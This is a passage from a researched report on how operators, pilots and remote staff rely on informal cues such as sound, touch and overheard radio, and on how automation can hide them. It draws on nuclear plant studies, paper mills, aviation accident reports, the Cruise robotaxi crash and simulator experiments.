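This loss is related to silent compensation. When an operator walks to the same valve every ten minutes, it is a sign to colleagues that something is wrong. The sign is much weaker if the operator makes those corrections from a chair, and it disappears if an automatic controller makes them, because nobody moves.

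The evidence on this point is thin. Savchenko and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed five experts on control rooms, but did not measure any effect on errors. They add that a breakdown in communication does not by itself make a plant unsafe, since plants have redundant safety systems and crew members usually catch such slips immediately. Carvalho (2006) provides some support. He studied nuclear operators at work and included collaboration among the skills the job requires.

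Savchenko and colleagues recommend briefings, training, having a second person check each action, and a shared screen that shows which procedure and step each operator is on. The screen could be more exact than a glance across the room, because seeing a colleague at a panel does not reveal which step they are on. But it probably would not show that the colleague looks puzzled and has been staring at one gauge for two minutes.

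### What field operators notice on their rounds

Control room operators sometimes rely on others to tell them how a machine looks or sounds. Nuclear plants employ field operators, who walk through the plant on every shift and report back. Passi, Pakarinen and Liinasuo (2024), in *Field Operators’ Visual Inspection Practices in the Operating Finnish Nuclear Power Plants*, interviewed five field operators, who together represented all five nuclear units operating in Finland. They had 7 to 15 years of experience, and all five called the inspection rounds their most important task.

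Each round takes one to about four hours, and operators arrange the rounds so that somebody inspects the entire facility every 24 hours. They record readings, but they also use every sense except taste. They look for damaged surfaces, leaks, open fire doors and misplaced objects. They feel for unusual vibration, heat and moisture. Smell reveals certain faults, and one operator said that experienced colleagues can smell when a machine is low on oil. Vision was the most important sense overall, although interviewees often rated hearing just as highly.

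Operators also reported the most trouble using their hearing. All the plants are noisy and the operators wear earmuffs, so they struggle to tell normal sounds from abnormal ones. They need to listen actively for signs of a fault inside the equipment, a skill that grows with experience.

Learning to read these cues takes a long time. New field operators start with months of classroom teaching, then walk the rounds under supervision, and need at least a year before they can go alone. One interviewee said full professional competence takes three to four years, because operators inspect some equipment so rarely that they have few chances to learn what is normal for it. How well they learn depends largely on the experienced colleague who trains them and on how motivated that colleague is. A new operator may therefore be officially qualified but still miss defects for some years.

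Field operators report what they notice to the control room by telephone, walkie-talkie or in writing. For the control room operator, this is perception mediated by a person, who can answer questions and go back for another look, unlike a fixed sensor. At two of the plants, field operators also carry a tablet that shows recorded values for five days and trends for the past 30 days, and can record pictures, video and sound. They can send the control room a recording of a sound they found odd, which begins to turn a tacit signal into documented evidence. The trends also show field operators slow changes that no single visit would reveal.

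The field operators choose the order of their route, and Passi and colleagues think this supports their motivation and sense of responsibility. At some plants, two operators swap areas between rounds, so each inspects what the other inspected last time. A later paper, *Recommendations for Developing Nuclear Power Plant Field Operators’ Visual Inspection Rounds* (2025), aimed to develop advice for supporting these rounds.

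### Touch and sound in the paper mills

Paper-makers once ran their machines mostly by hand, eye and ear, whereas nuclear operators have always had instruments and automatic control. The paper industry therefore shows more clearly what such cues can do when operators have little else to go on. For *Memories of a Dying Industry*, the historian Stefan Krebs (2017) studied the Frogmore mill in Hertfordshire, England, where a small team still makes paper on a machine built in 1902. He watched the team work, interviewed them and former employees, and read the trade's old handbooks.

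The paper-makers walked up and down the machine all the time, reaching between the hot drying cylinders to check the moving sheet's moisture by touch. The moisture has to fall by the right amount at each stage, because paper that is too dry becomes brittle and full of static. At the end of the machine they ran a hand over the growing reel. A thin spot in the sheet builds up into a ridge like a rope, and they could feel it starting and adjust the pressure at that point.

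The paper-makers also listened to the suction boxes, which draw water out of the wet pulp. When the pulp gets wetter, the vacuum works harder and gets louder. One possible cause is that the mill has refined the fibers too much, which makes them hold more water, so the noise at the machine could indicate a problem earlier in the process. Krebs borrows a distinction between monitory listening, for whether something is wrong, and diagnostic listening, for what is wrong. The paper-makers took a steady drone to mean that all was well, and when it changed, they went to find the source.

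In terms of the earlier equations, the operators heard u, the machine's effort, as well as checking y, the paper. The suction box got louder when it had to work harder, so they could hear the change without a specially designed display.

Operators needed more than their senses to run the machine. Industrial psychologists who studied paper mills in the 1960s and 1970s noted a delay between an adjustment and its effect. Operators often did not know exactly how long the delay was, but they developed a feel for it. That feel may not carry over to other equipment. In the early 1960s, Frogmore bought a new type of machine that was so unfamiliar to the workers that running it wasted a great deal of raw material. The mill shut it down about ten years later. The machine itself may have been part of the problem.

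The best-known study of what happened when computers arrived is *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), by the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, who studied three paper mills along with a bank, an insurer and other companies. In a passage that Krebs quotes, Zuboff describes the old skill as "knowledge that accrues to the sentient body in the course of its activity". According to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a Christian Science Monitor review of the book, pulp mill operators had to stop checking the pulp firsthand and monitor a computer instead. The work became cleaner and safer for people who had been reaching between hot cylinders, but some of them now depended on a machine they did not trust. One person Zuboff interviewed compared it to driving "with your lights out and someone else pushing the accelerator".

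The review reports that other workers came to trust the computer completely and could no longer recognize a real problem on the mill floor unless it appeared on the screen. This loss differs from those described so far because the workers could still sense the cue but had stopped using it, or had never learned to. Restoring the sound or smell would not help such workers without training.

Zuboff thought that computers could add information as well as take it away. In her theory, which Burton-Jones sets out in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, information technology can "automate", by doing tasks that people used to do, and "informate", by recording data about the work that passes through it. People can study these records to learn things about the process that nobody could have felt by hand. For example, a paper-maker at the reel can feel a ridge forming, but would need records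 to find out that such ridges tend to follow a certain grade of pulp. Learning from records requires what Zuboff calls intellective skills, which include abstraction, explicit inference and reasoning about procedures.

Whether workers get this benefit depends on the company. Zuboff found that managers often restricted access to the new information because it threatened their authority, and that many companies invested in automating and neglected the rest. Workers in those mills lost the old cues and got little in return. Information systems researchers cite Zuboff's book very often, but Burton-Jones found that they have used its theory only in a limited and piecemeal way, so the citations are weak evidence that the theory has held up to testing.

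### How much these cues are worth

Both the nuclear and the paper studies show that skilled people use sound, smell, touch and the sight of their colleagues. It is harder to say what a plant would lose without these cues. A good sensor is probably better than a person at detecting a known fault in a known machine, and Greene and Casada's preference for spectral analysis of pumps is consistent with this. A sensor can also run continuously, while a field operator comes by perhaps once a day.

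Some arithmetic shows how much the visits matter. Suppose a field operator passes a machine every 24 hours and has a 30% chance of noticing a certain fault on each visit, regardless of earlier misses. The 30% figure is invented, and deliberately low because the plants are noisy and the operators wear earmuffs.

| How long the fault is noticeable before the machine fails | Chance that a round catches it |
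|---|---|
| 6 hours | 7.5% |
| 1 day | 30% |
| 3 days | 66% |
| 7 days | 92% |

An operator who makes daily rounds has only a one in four chance of visiting during a six-hour fault. If the fault lasts a week, the operator visits seven times, so even a mediocre observer is likely to notice it. Daily rounds are thus a reasonable defense against slow wear but a poor one against anything fast, even when the observer is equally skilled in both cases.

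The table overstates how well repeated rounds catch a fault if the misses have a common cause. When a louder machine next door drowns out the sound, every operator will miss it on every visit, and a week of rounds is no better than a single round. Having operators swap areas helps when one person's habits or inattention cause the misses, but not when noise does. A vibration sensor bolted to the casing is less affected by that noise, so it provides a useful second cue.

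People can notice a wider range of problems than sensors can. On a single round, a field operator can notice an oil smell, a wet floor and an open fire door, even if no one specified them in advance. The industry is trying to narrow this gap. EPRI Journal's *A Wireless Eye in Nuclear Plants* (2017) describes an initiative by EPRI, a power industry research institute, to automate monitoring and inspection in nuclear plants, including with wireless sensors. If sensors take over most rounds, plants will also have to consider how operators will get the three or four years of practice that the remaining inspections require.

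None of these studies shows how often a tacit signal prevented harm. Interviews depend on what people can put into words, and some cues are hard to describe. Woods and Hollnagel describe a team that watched nuclear operators handle simulated faults in the year after the Three Mile Island accident. One operator kept moving to the reactor controls when the observers could see no reason to. When the observers asked the operators what had prompted them to check, they got only vague answers.

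People can also exaggerate the usefulness of these cues in interviews. The Finnish operators were judging the importance of their own job, and the paper-makers were looking back on a craft that had nearly disappeared. People are also likely to remember the time they smelled a fault better than the times they smelled something and found nothing.

Observation avoids some of these problems, but serious faults are rare. Suppose operators at a plant prevent one serious failure a year because they notice a sound or smell. Observers who spend 200 of the year's 8,760 hours there have about a 2% chance of being present when it happens. The Canadian team could see what operators routinely did, but could hardly have measured how many failures it prevented.

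A plant could compare operators' senses with its instruments by keeping a fairly simple log. Each time a field operator suspected a fault from a sound, smell or touch, they would write down the cue before looking at any reading. Someone else would record what the instruments showed then and what the mechanics eventually found. The log would also need to include faults that the sensors caught and the operators missed. A few years of entries from several plants would show how often each source detected a fault first, how often it was wrong, and which faults only one of them found.

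## Accident reports: cues that were missing, unnoticed or misleading

Observers are seldom present for a serious failure, but accident investigators can often reconstruct it second by second from recorders, damage and interviews. The most useful reports for judging lost cues cover both what the controller did and what the people noticed, because readers can then tell a missing cue from one that somebody overlooked.

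### Autopilots that made their corrections in plain sight

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle and then lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot held the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, recovered the flight data. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives this sequence:

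| Time | Control wheel | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | centered | level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

This accident is a real example of the growing fault described by the equations. For more than two and a half minutes, the trouble showed in the wheel but hardly at all in the bank angle, and the heading drifted by only about 4 degrees. Once the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft went from a slight left bank to a steep right one in 67 seconds. The captain then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and the aircraft rolled over and dived. He regained full control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

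Uneven thrust is properly corrected with the rudder, which the autopilot could not move. The NTSB found that, apart from the falling airspeed, only the wheel's growing deflection showed that control was getting worse. The captain's regular instrument scan did not include the wheel, and the captain's hands were not on it. Yet the signal was not purely tacit, because the training manual told pilots who lost an engine with the autopilot on to adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly centered, and then disconnect the autopilot. The captain had not begun this procedure.

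In the last minute the captain also missed what an instrument was showing. The attitude indicator, which shows bank and pitch, was right next to the airspeed indicator and displayed the roll for about 50 seconds while the captain watched the airspeed. A relief flight engineer who had come forward to help felt "a little slip in the aircraft" but assumed that the captain was correcting it. During the dive, in cloud, the pilots lost their sense of which way was up and wrongly decided that the attitude indicators had failed. Seeing the horizon helped the captain recover once the aircraft dropped out of the cloud, but bodily sensation had probably made things worse at the start of the dive.

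The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. It also wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Norman blamed missing feedback for the same events. The two accounts are compatible but imply different remedies, training captains in the first case and changing the autopilot in the second. The NTSB's report contains no new recommendations of either kind.

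A fuel leak on a three-engine airliner ended much better. According to the captain's 1987 report, quoted by Norman, the second officer was feeding all three engines from the number 2 tank but saw the level in the number 3 tank dropping. The captain sent the second officer to the cabin to look at the wing, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. The captain had the first officer disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft started to roll, confirming that it was out of balance. The second officer returned and reported fuel swirling off the wing. By then the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds.

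The wheel was in view here as well, but nobody noticed that it was turned until a gauge reading led them to look. Three independent checks saved the situation: the gauge, a look through the window, and a brief test of how the aircraft behaved without its controller. The account is a crew member's voluntary report, which no investigator verified. It does not establish how long the wheel had been turned before anyone noticed.

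An autopilot was also flying when an American Eagle ATR-72, a twin-engine turboprop, went out of control near Chicago on October 31, 1994, killing all 68 people on board. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, the aircraft had been circling in icing conditions and was descending to 8,000 feet when it rolled without any command. The NTSB attributed the loss of control to a sudden reversal of the forces on the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft, after a ridge of ice formed on the wing. The NTSB calculated that keeping the wings level at the onset took 60 pounds of force on the control wheel.

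The autopilot may have hidden less from the crew in this crash than in the China Airlines accident, because the reversal was sudden, whereas the China Airlines aircraft lost thrust slowly. A pilot holding the wheel may have felt little of use before the reversal happened. The investigators disagreed about a different kind of cue, a written warning. According to the journalist Graham Warwick, the NTSB thought that an explicit warning in the flight manual about unexpected autopilot disconnections and violent wheel movements could have prevented the accident. The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, replied that company policy already told crews to leave such icing and that this crew's failure to do so led directly to the crash.

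### Signals that pointed the wrong way

On March 28, 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, and the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened automatically. When the pressure fell seconds later, the control system cut the power holding the valve open, and a light on the panel went out. The operators took the unlit light to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving power. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before somebody shut a backup valve.

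No sensor measured the valve's position directly, but one indicator appeared to show it. There was indirect evidence in the heat of the pipe beyond the valve, but the operators expected that pipe to be hot because the valve had been leaking before the accident. Gauges on the tank that collected the escaping coolant would have helped, but they were behind the main panels. A rising water level in one vessel suggested that the system had too much water when it had too little, so the operators throttled back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically.

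At Three Mile Island, the automation correctly ran the emergency cooling pumps, and operators misled by their instruments overrode it. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have remained a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also criticized their training, their procedures and the control room. Showing the operators the valve's actual position might have helped, but giving them more authority to intervene would not have. Software has the same flaw as the valve light when it reports a task as done merely because it issued the command.

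The crew of Air France Flight 447 had several genuine cues and misread or ignored most of them. Over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes, and the measured speeds became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot flying pulled the nose up too hard and for too long. The aircraft climbed, lost speed, stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

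The two sidesticks on this Airbus are not linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other stick stays still. The BEA observed in its 2012 final report that one pilot cannot easily see the other's inputs, and that flying at night in cloud made the aircraft's attitude harder to monitor. The second pilot did not know at first that the aircraft was climbing, and worked it out from the instruments. But that pilot was also busy reading failure messages. The 747's crew had missed their control wheel moving in full view, so the accident alone cannot show that linked sticks would have saved Flight 447, and experiments are needed to compare the two designs.

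Another cue was not displayed. A monitoring function designed to react when several probes ice up had triggered the change of mode, so the computers had strong evidence of the problem. The crew saw a list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message that the airspeed was unreliable. A different display could have helped here without any new sensor.

The stall warning, a synthetic voice and a cricket sound, was loud and explicit, but neither pilot mentioned it. A different alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the main stall warning, and the BEA could not rule out that the crew failed to identify the stall warning when it began. They may also have heard and dismissed it. In earlier incidents that the BEA examined, almost all the crews who had heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant.

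The aircraft was also shaking. Airflow breaking away from the wing causes this vibration, called buffet, and designers expected it to be so intrusive that a crew would realize their mistake. But pilots had wrongly learned to associate buffet with flying too fast, and the BEA thinks the pilot flying may have taken the shaking and the rush of air as signs of excessive speed. The pilot said, "I have the impression we have speed", and pulled the thrust back to idle. The flight director, a set of display bars that shows pilots what attitude to fly, at times indicated a climb, which may have made the stall warning seem even less believable.

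This case suggests that restoring physical cues may not be enough. Pilots feel buffet directly, yet here it seems to have supported the wrong diagnosis. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and must have noticed the shaking, the warning and the steep nose-up attitude, but did not identify the stall either. Like Bainbridge's operator who has to take over in a hurry, the captain could perceive the current cues but had missed the events that led to them.

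AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the start of the BEA's list of causes, from the inconsistent airspeeds to "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The detailed analysis puts more weight on training, because neither pilot had practiced flying the aircraft manually at high altitude.

### A robotaxi and its remote staff

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the consultancy Exponent.

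The second movement began with a wrong inference. Just before the impact, the vehicle's laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, so the collision software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classed the event as a side impact. The car therefore began to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop.

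Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from the two investigations. Together with Cruise's account of the night, they give this sequence:

| Time after impact | What the vehicle did | What people at Cruise could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 seconds | Stopped briefly, then began to pull over | Nothing yet, or a 3-second clip of the impact |
| Within 5 seconds | Was still dragging the pedestrian | Remote staff in Arizona connected to slightly delayed video and sound |
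| 8.8 seconds | Came to its final stop | The same live connection |
| 3 minutes | Sent a 14-second video | The collision, without the dragging |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | (back at a Cruise facility) | A full 45-second video was ready, but nobody received a notice |
| 6 hours 16 minutes | | An engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath |

Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. A side camera on the car recorded the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and did not classify or track them. Her body also resisted the car's motion, making a wheel spin. The software misread the mismatch between the wheels as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. This may have spared her a much longer drag, since the car could have driven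 on for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

It is less clear what the remote staff understood. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. The best evidence is notes from interviews that a Cruise employee held about a week later. One operator had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could see and hear the bumps, while another had seen the car already pulling over. Koopman infers that the staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. This inference goes further than the notes, because someone can see a car pull over without realizing that a person is under it. Quinn Emanuel never interviewed these operators because one declined and the other did not reply.

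Even an operator who understood the situation immediately could have done little. The car had begun pulling over before anyone was watching. If the connection took the full five seconds, the car would have kept moving for less than four more seconds, and the video was delayed. Koopman argues that after a collision a vehicle should wait briefly for a person to assess the scene. That would leave more cars standing in traffic, which San Francisco had already criticized Cruise for.

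The failure inside the company unfolded more slowly. The remote staff described the event as a minor collision, and 20 minutes after the impact Cruise's incident team gave it a correspondingly low severity rating. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car. The engineer who worked out what had happened, at 3:45 a.m., used data the car had sent to the remote assistance center within seconds of the impact. The data were available, in Woods and Sarter's sense, for six hours while the people handling the crisis relied on the "minor collision" label and a clip that ended too soon.

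Two cautions apply to using the case as evidence about AI. First, Exponent describes the software that predicts road users' movements as a deep-learning model, but the collision response that went wrong applied thresholds and fixed categories to imperfect tracking. The failure came from that combination and was not peculiar to machine learning. Second, the company paid for both investigations while it was trying to regain its permits, and many technical passages are blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the most favorable picture possible.

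### Why accident reports cannot supply rates

Accident reports cover cases in which a cue failed to help and leave out most of those in which it worked. Suppose that in one year autopilots correct for 1,000 slowly growing faults, crews notice the turned wheel in 990 of them, and one of the other ten ends in an accident. The year's accident reports would include only that one case, and a reader could easily conclude that pilots never notice the wheel.

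The same gap hides the benefits of automation. Nobody counts the flights on which an autopilot corrected for a fault and the crew had time to deal with it, or on which a tired pilot would have done worse by hand. Norman notes that airline accident rates fell as automation spread. Other things also improved in those decades, so the decline does not prove that automation caused it, but it makes it implausible that the harm from silent compensation cancels out the gains.

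Investigators sometimes find part of the missing comparison. The same engine on the China Airlines 747 had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights in the preceding four days. Both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued to their destinations. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve had also stuck open in 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island. The operators were misled in much the same way, but the reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. These cases suggest that the hidden faults were survivable and that timing, workload and luck did much to determine the outcome, but there are too few of them to estimate a rate.

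Hindsight adds another distortion. To explain the 747 accident, the NTSB made an animation of the flight that continuously displayed the position of the control wheel, as a number and a moving graphic, next to the engine readings. Anyone who watches it can see the wheel moving gradually toward its limit. The captain had no such display, and he also had to worry about the loss of airspeed. The BEA's review of earlier airspeed failures helps correct for hindsight by showing that other crews, who landed safely, had also doubted the stall warning. Doubting it was therefore closer to the normal reaction than to one crew's blunder.

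Informal cues also leave less evidence than instruments do. The 747's flight recorder stored the angle of the control wheel, but nothing recorded what the captain felt through the seat. The cockpit voice recorder might have captured a remark about it, but it kept only the last 30 minutes and ran until after the landing, so it recorded over the conversation. For Flight 447, the BEA could write only that the crew had "likely felt" the buffet. Accident reports may therefore understate how much people rely on informal cues, although hindsight also makes those cues seem easier to notice than they were.

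## Surveys and simulator trials: overheard radio and moving controls in aviation

Researchers can stage the same event in a flight simulator for one crew after another and record who notices it, including crews for whom nothing goes wrong. Accident investigators rarely have that comparison. Aviation researchers have used simulators to study two informal cues: radio talk meant for other aircraft, and cockpit controls that move while another pilot or the automation is in charge.

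### What pilots overhear, and why text removes it

An air traffic controller talks to all the aircraft in one area on a shared voice frequency, so each crew also hears the instructions to other aircraft and the replies. Information overheard this way is called party-line information. A crew that hears the aircraft ahead report turbulence, for example, can turn on the seat belt sign before anyone warns them. *Identification of Important "Party Line" Informational Elements* (Midkiff and Hansman, 1992) lists some subtler uses. The amount of talk shows how busy the controller is, a tense voice conveys urgency, and background chatter reassures a crew that their radio still works.

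A text link sends each message to only one aircraft, so the crew reads its own clearance on a screen or printout and doesn't learn what the controller told anyone else. Crews without the equipment lose information too, because they no longer overhear the aircraft that have switched to text. Many international pilots compared the prospect to flying in a country where the other crews speak an unfamiliar language.

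Text still has advantages over voice radio. On a crowded frequency, people talk over each other, forget long instructions and sometimes acknowledge messages meant for other aircraft. US crews and controllers filed more than 14,000 safety reports in 1985 and 1986, and a quarter involved problems passing information between air and ground. Crews can reread a text message and may be able to load it straight into the flight computer. Most of what a crew overhears on the radio is also irrelevant to them. In recordings from the Chicago area, about 90% of transmissions involving arriving aircraft contained something that might help another crew, but normally only a small fraction mattered to any particular aircraft.

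### What pilots said it was worth

In *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications*, Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff (1995) at MIT asked pilots to rate items of party-line information, such as windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or the next radio frequency, from 1 to 5. Of all the ratings, 42% were 5 ("critical") and 28% were 4 ("important"), while 1 meant "trivial". The share of critical ratings was highest near the airport, at over 40% in the terminal area and on final approach, and fell below 30% in cruise. But general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military, valued the information about equally in every phase of flight.

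These ratings probably overstate the value of overhearing. A pilot who gives a 5 to "aircraft on landing runway" may mainly mean that it's vital to know about such an aircraft, however they find out. The pilots also rated how available and how accurate each item was. Controller errors and traffic that no controller is directing scored disproportionately low on both. So pilots wanted to catch controllers' mistakes by listening but doubted that they could.

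### What crews did in the simulator

Midkiff and Hansman tested how seven airline crews used the information in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The crews flew between Los Angeles, San Francisco and Sacramento while staff played the controller and the other aircraft on the radio. The script included nine events based on items that pilots had rated highly. An experienced airline pilot used recordings and notes to judge whether each crew was unaware of each event, was aware of it, or acted on it. Changing a switch, adjusting the flight path and questioning the controller all counted as action. For three of the events, technical problems or a script error left six crews to score.

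| What the crew could overhear | Unaware | Aware, no action | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ahead report windshear on final approach | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Other aircraft in the holding pattern get very long delays | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Aircraft ahead report turbulence | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Another aircraft does not acknowledge an order to stop at a taxiway crossing | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The aircraft ahead is slow to leave the landing runway | 0 | 7 | 0 |
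| A crossing aircraft cannot see the crew's aircraft during its climb | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| The controller turns the next aircraft toward the runway but forgets the crew's | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A light aircraft heads for the holding pattern | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| The tower sends an aircraft across the runway during the crew's take-off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Crews acted in 17 of 20 cases when the talk concerned weather or delays, but in only 2 of 40 when it concerned traffic. Most actions were modest. After the windshear reports, crews adjusted their approach speed and often reviewed the escape maneuver. After the turbulence reports, they typically switched on the seat belt sign.

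All seven crews discussed the aircraft on their landing runway and prepared to abandon the approach, but none abandoned it until the tower told them to. Five crews were scored as "aware" of the forgotten turn merely because they knew they were in a line of arriving aircraft, but none detected that the controller had overlooked them.

The runway crossing is the most worrying case. In low visibility, the tower cleared the crew to take off and shortly afterwards cleared another aircraft to cross the same runway ahead of them. An overheard clearance may be the only warning a crew gets of such an error, and all six crews missed it while they were busy setting take-off power. Most crews also missed the light aircraft while they were checking their fuel and deciding where to divert.

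Midkiff and Hansman concluded that pilots use overheard talk mainly for planning, when they have time, and take in little of it during short bursts of heavy work. This helps explain the gap between pilots' ratings and their behavior, since they value the information most near the airport, where they often have the least attention to spare. But workload is probably not the whole explanation, because every crew noticed both events on final approach, which is also a busy time. Perhaps crews about to land are already listening for news of the runway.

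Crews who noticed traffic also had reasons not to act. Pilots are reluctant to suggest that a controller has made a mistake, and they assume the controller can see more than they can. Turning away from traffic that isn't there has worse consequences than switching on a seat belt sign unnecessarily. The simulator also had no collision-avoidance display for checking what crews had heard. Some of this inaction was reasonable, because a single unreliable cue often justifies only more vigilance.

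Overhearing the aircraft ahead may have prepared crews to react faster. When the tower's order to abandon the landing came by voice, crews took an average of 6.0 seconds to stop descending and lost 48 feet, compared with 8.3 seconds and 69 feet when it came as text. Crews in the voice condition had overheard the aircraft ahead struggling to clear the runway, but they also had nothing to read and could hear the urgency in the controller's voice. Midkiff and Hansman could not separate these explanations. The difference could also be partly chance, since there were six runs in each condition and the times overlapped (4 to 9 seconds for voice, 5 to 11 for text).

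### What listening costs

*The effects of party line communication on flight task performance* (Hodgetts, Farmer and colleagues, 2005) tested the hypothesis that background talk harms other work even when people try to ignore it. Twelve students did four cockpit-like tasks at once with an irrelevant story, the same story played backwards, or silence in one ear. They responded significantly more slowly to drifting gauges when they heard normal speech, although watching gauges involves no listening. They also tended to miss more traffic conflicts with either kind of speech, but this result was not statistically significant. Their steering was unaffected.

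The researchers then had four crews each make six landings in a Boeing 747 simulator. On three landings the crews heard only the radio calls they needed, and on the other three they also heard calls to and from other aircraft. Pilots rated their workload, frustration and distraction higher with the extra calls. They also took longer over the descent checklist, which requires some discussion, but not over two simpler ones. They held the aircraft equally steady in both conditions, but their touchdown points varied more on flights with the extra calls, which surprised the researchers because the radio had been almost silent on final approach.

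This is fair evidence that following the party line takes effort, and it fits with the crews who heard nothing during take-off. But the researchers measured only that effort and didn't test what the pilots learned from listening.

A later experiment on a desktop simulator compared complete voice and text systems. Two-pilot crews flew one 40-minute flight with each, and the text system also sent them messages about events on the flight. Workload did not differ significantly, nor did how quickly and accurately the crews answered questions about their situation. A null result from a low-fidelity simulator is weak evidence that the two systems are equal, but it does suggest that crews using text need not be much worse informed if designers replace some of the information they lose.

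### Shared displays as a replacement

A designer can send crews the lost information in a form that doesn't depend on their listening at the right moment. Farley (1999), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Shared Information*, tried this with six pairs of one airline pilot and one air traffic controller. Each pair worked through three scenarios with storms and heavy traffic, each of them twice. In one run, only the pilot had a weather display and only the controller had a traffic display. In the other, a data link gave both people both kinds of information.

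With the shared displays, pilots showed they were aware of 56% of the staged traffic conflicts, up from 0%. Controllers' awareness of the staged weather problems rose from 50% to 94%. The 0% figure understates what the pilots knew, because controllers often resolved a conflict before the pilot could react, and Farley classed those cases as ambiguous.

Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow in five of the 36 runs, all without the shared displays. Two cases were serious. Several crews were asking to fly through the same gap in a storm that the controller could not see, and in one case two aircraft at the same altitude passed within 100 feet. The other three were borderline, and two of those began with a pilot's slip. If each incident was equally likely to happen with or without the displays, all five would occur without them about one time in 32, and both serious ones would do so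 one time in four.

Pilots tend to defer to controllers about traffic because controllers know more about it, so giving both the same information might lead to arguments. *The Effect of Shared Information on Pilot/Controller Situation Awareness and Re-Route Negotiation* (Farley, Hansman and colleagues, 1998) reported slightly more negotiation over routes after the first five pairs, but the difference nearly disappeared when the sixth pair was included. The experiment shows that displays can add a great deal to the party line, but not that they can replace it, because the voice radio stayed on throughout.

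Farley also measured how accurate an informal cue was, which few researchers have done. Controllers without a weather display infer where storms are from the routes aircraft fly and the detours pilots request. After each run without the shared displays, the controllers drew the storms from memory. Across those runs, the drawings covered only 62 of the 135 stretches of airway that storms had blocked, and they wrongly covered 46 of the 333 clear stretches.

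The controllers' drawings of the storms closely followed the detours that pilots had negotiated. Some controllers drew storms where other aircraft had flown straight through with little or no radio contact. They seem to have overlooked these quiet flights as evidence of clear air. They might have done better in normal work, where some controllers mark storms on the screen in grease pencil as they go.

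### Thrust levers that move, and levers that stay still

Many airliners have an autothrust system, which adjusts engine power automatically. In the conventional design, a motor moves the pilots' thrust levers to match the power. In the Airbus A320, the levers stay where the pilot left them while the power changes. Moving levers show pilots what the autothrust is doing, and can reveal a fault while the speed still looks normal.

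*Pilot performance in automated cockpits* describes an experiment in which eight recently licensed pilots flew both designs in a moving simulator. They typically detected problems sooner with the moving levers, felt more certain of how much thrust the engines were producing, and preferred that design afterwards. The researchers were surprised that a lever failing to move when the pilot expected it to was a strong cue. They suggest that the levers mainly gave prompt feedback on actions the pilots had just requested, and did less to alert them to unexpected events.

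That distinction may help explain why the crew of the China Airlines 747 did not react to their turned control wheel. They had not commanded any change, so they had no particular movement to look for, whereas a pilot who has just pressed a button that should add power knows how the levers should move.

Pilots who used fixed levers at work saw advantages in both designs. *British Airways Airbus A320 Pilots' Autothrust Survey* (1991) concluded that fixed levers were better for switching autothrust on and selecting standard power settings, while moving levers were better for switching it off and providing information.

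### Linked and unlinked sidesticks

In older airliners, rods and cables join the two pilots' control columns, so when one pilot pulls, the other column moves too. Electronic controls let manufacturers remove these parts to save weight and simplify the aircraft, which usually also removed the link between the pilots. The sidesticks that replaced the columns in many aircraft are also hard for the other pilot to see, because they are small and sit on the outer sides of the cockpit. Field and Harris's *A comparative survey of the utility of cross-cockpit linkages* reports answers from 157 airline pilots, which suggest that removing the links may have made communication in the cockpit worse.

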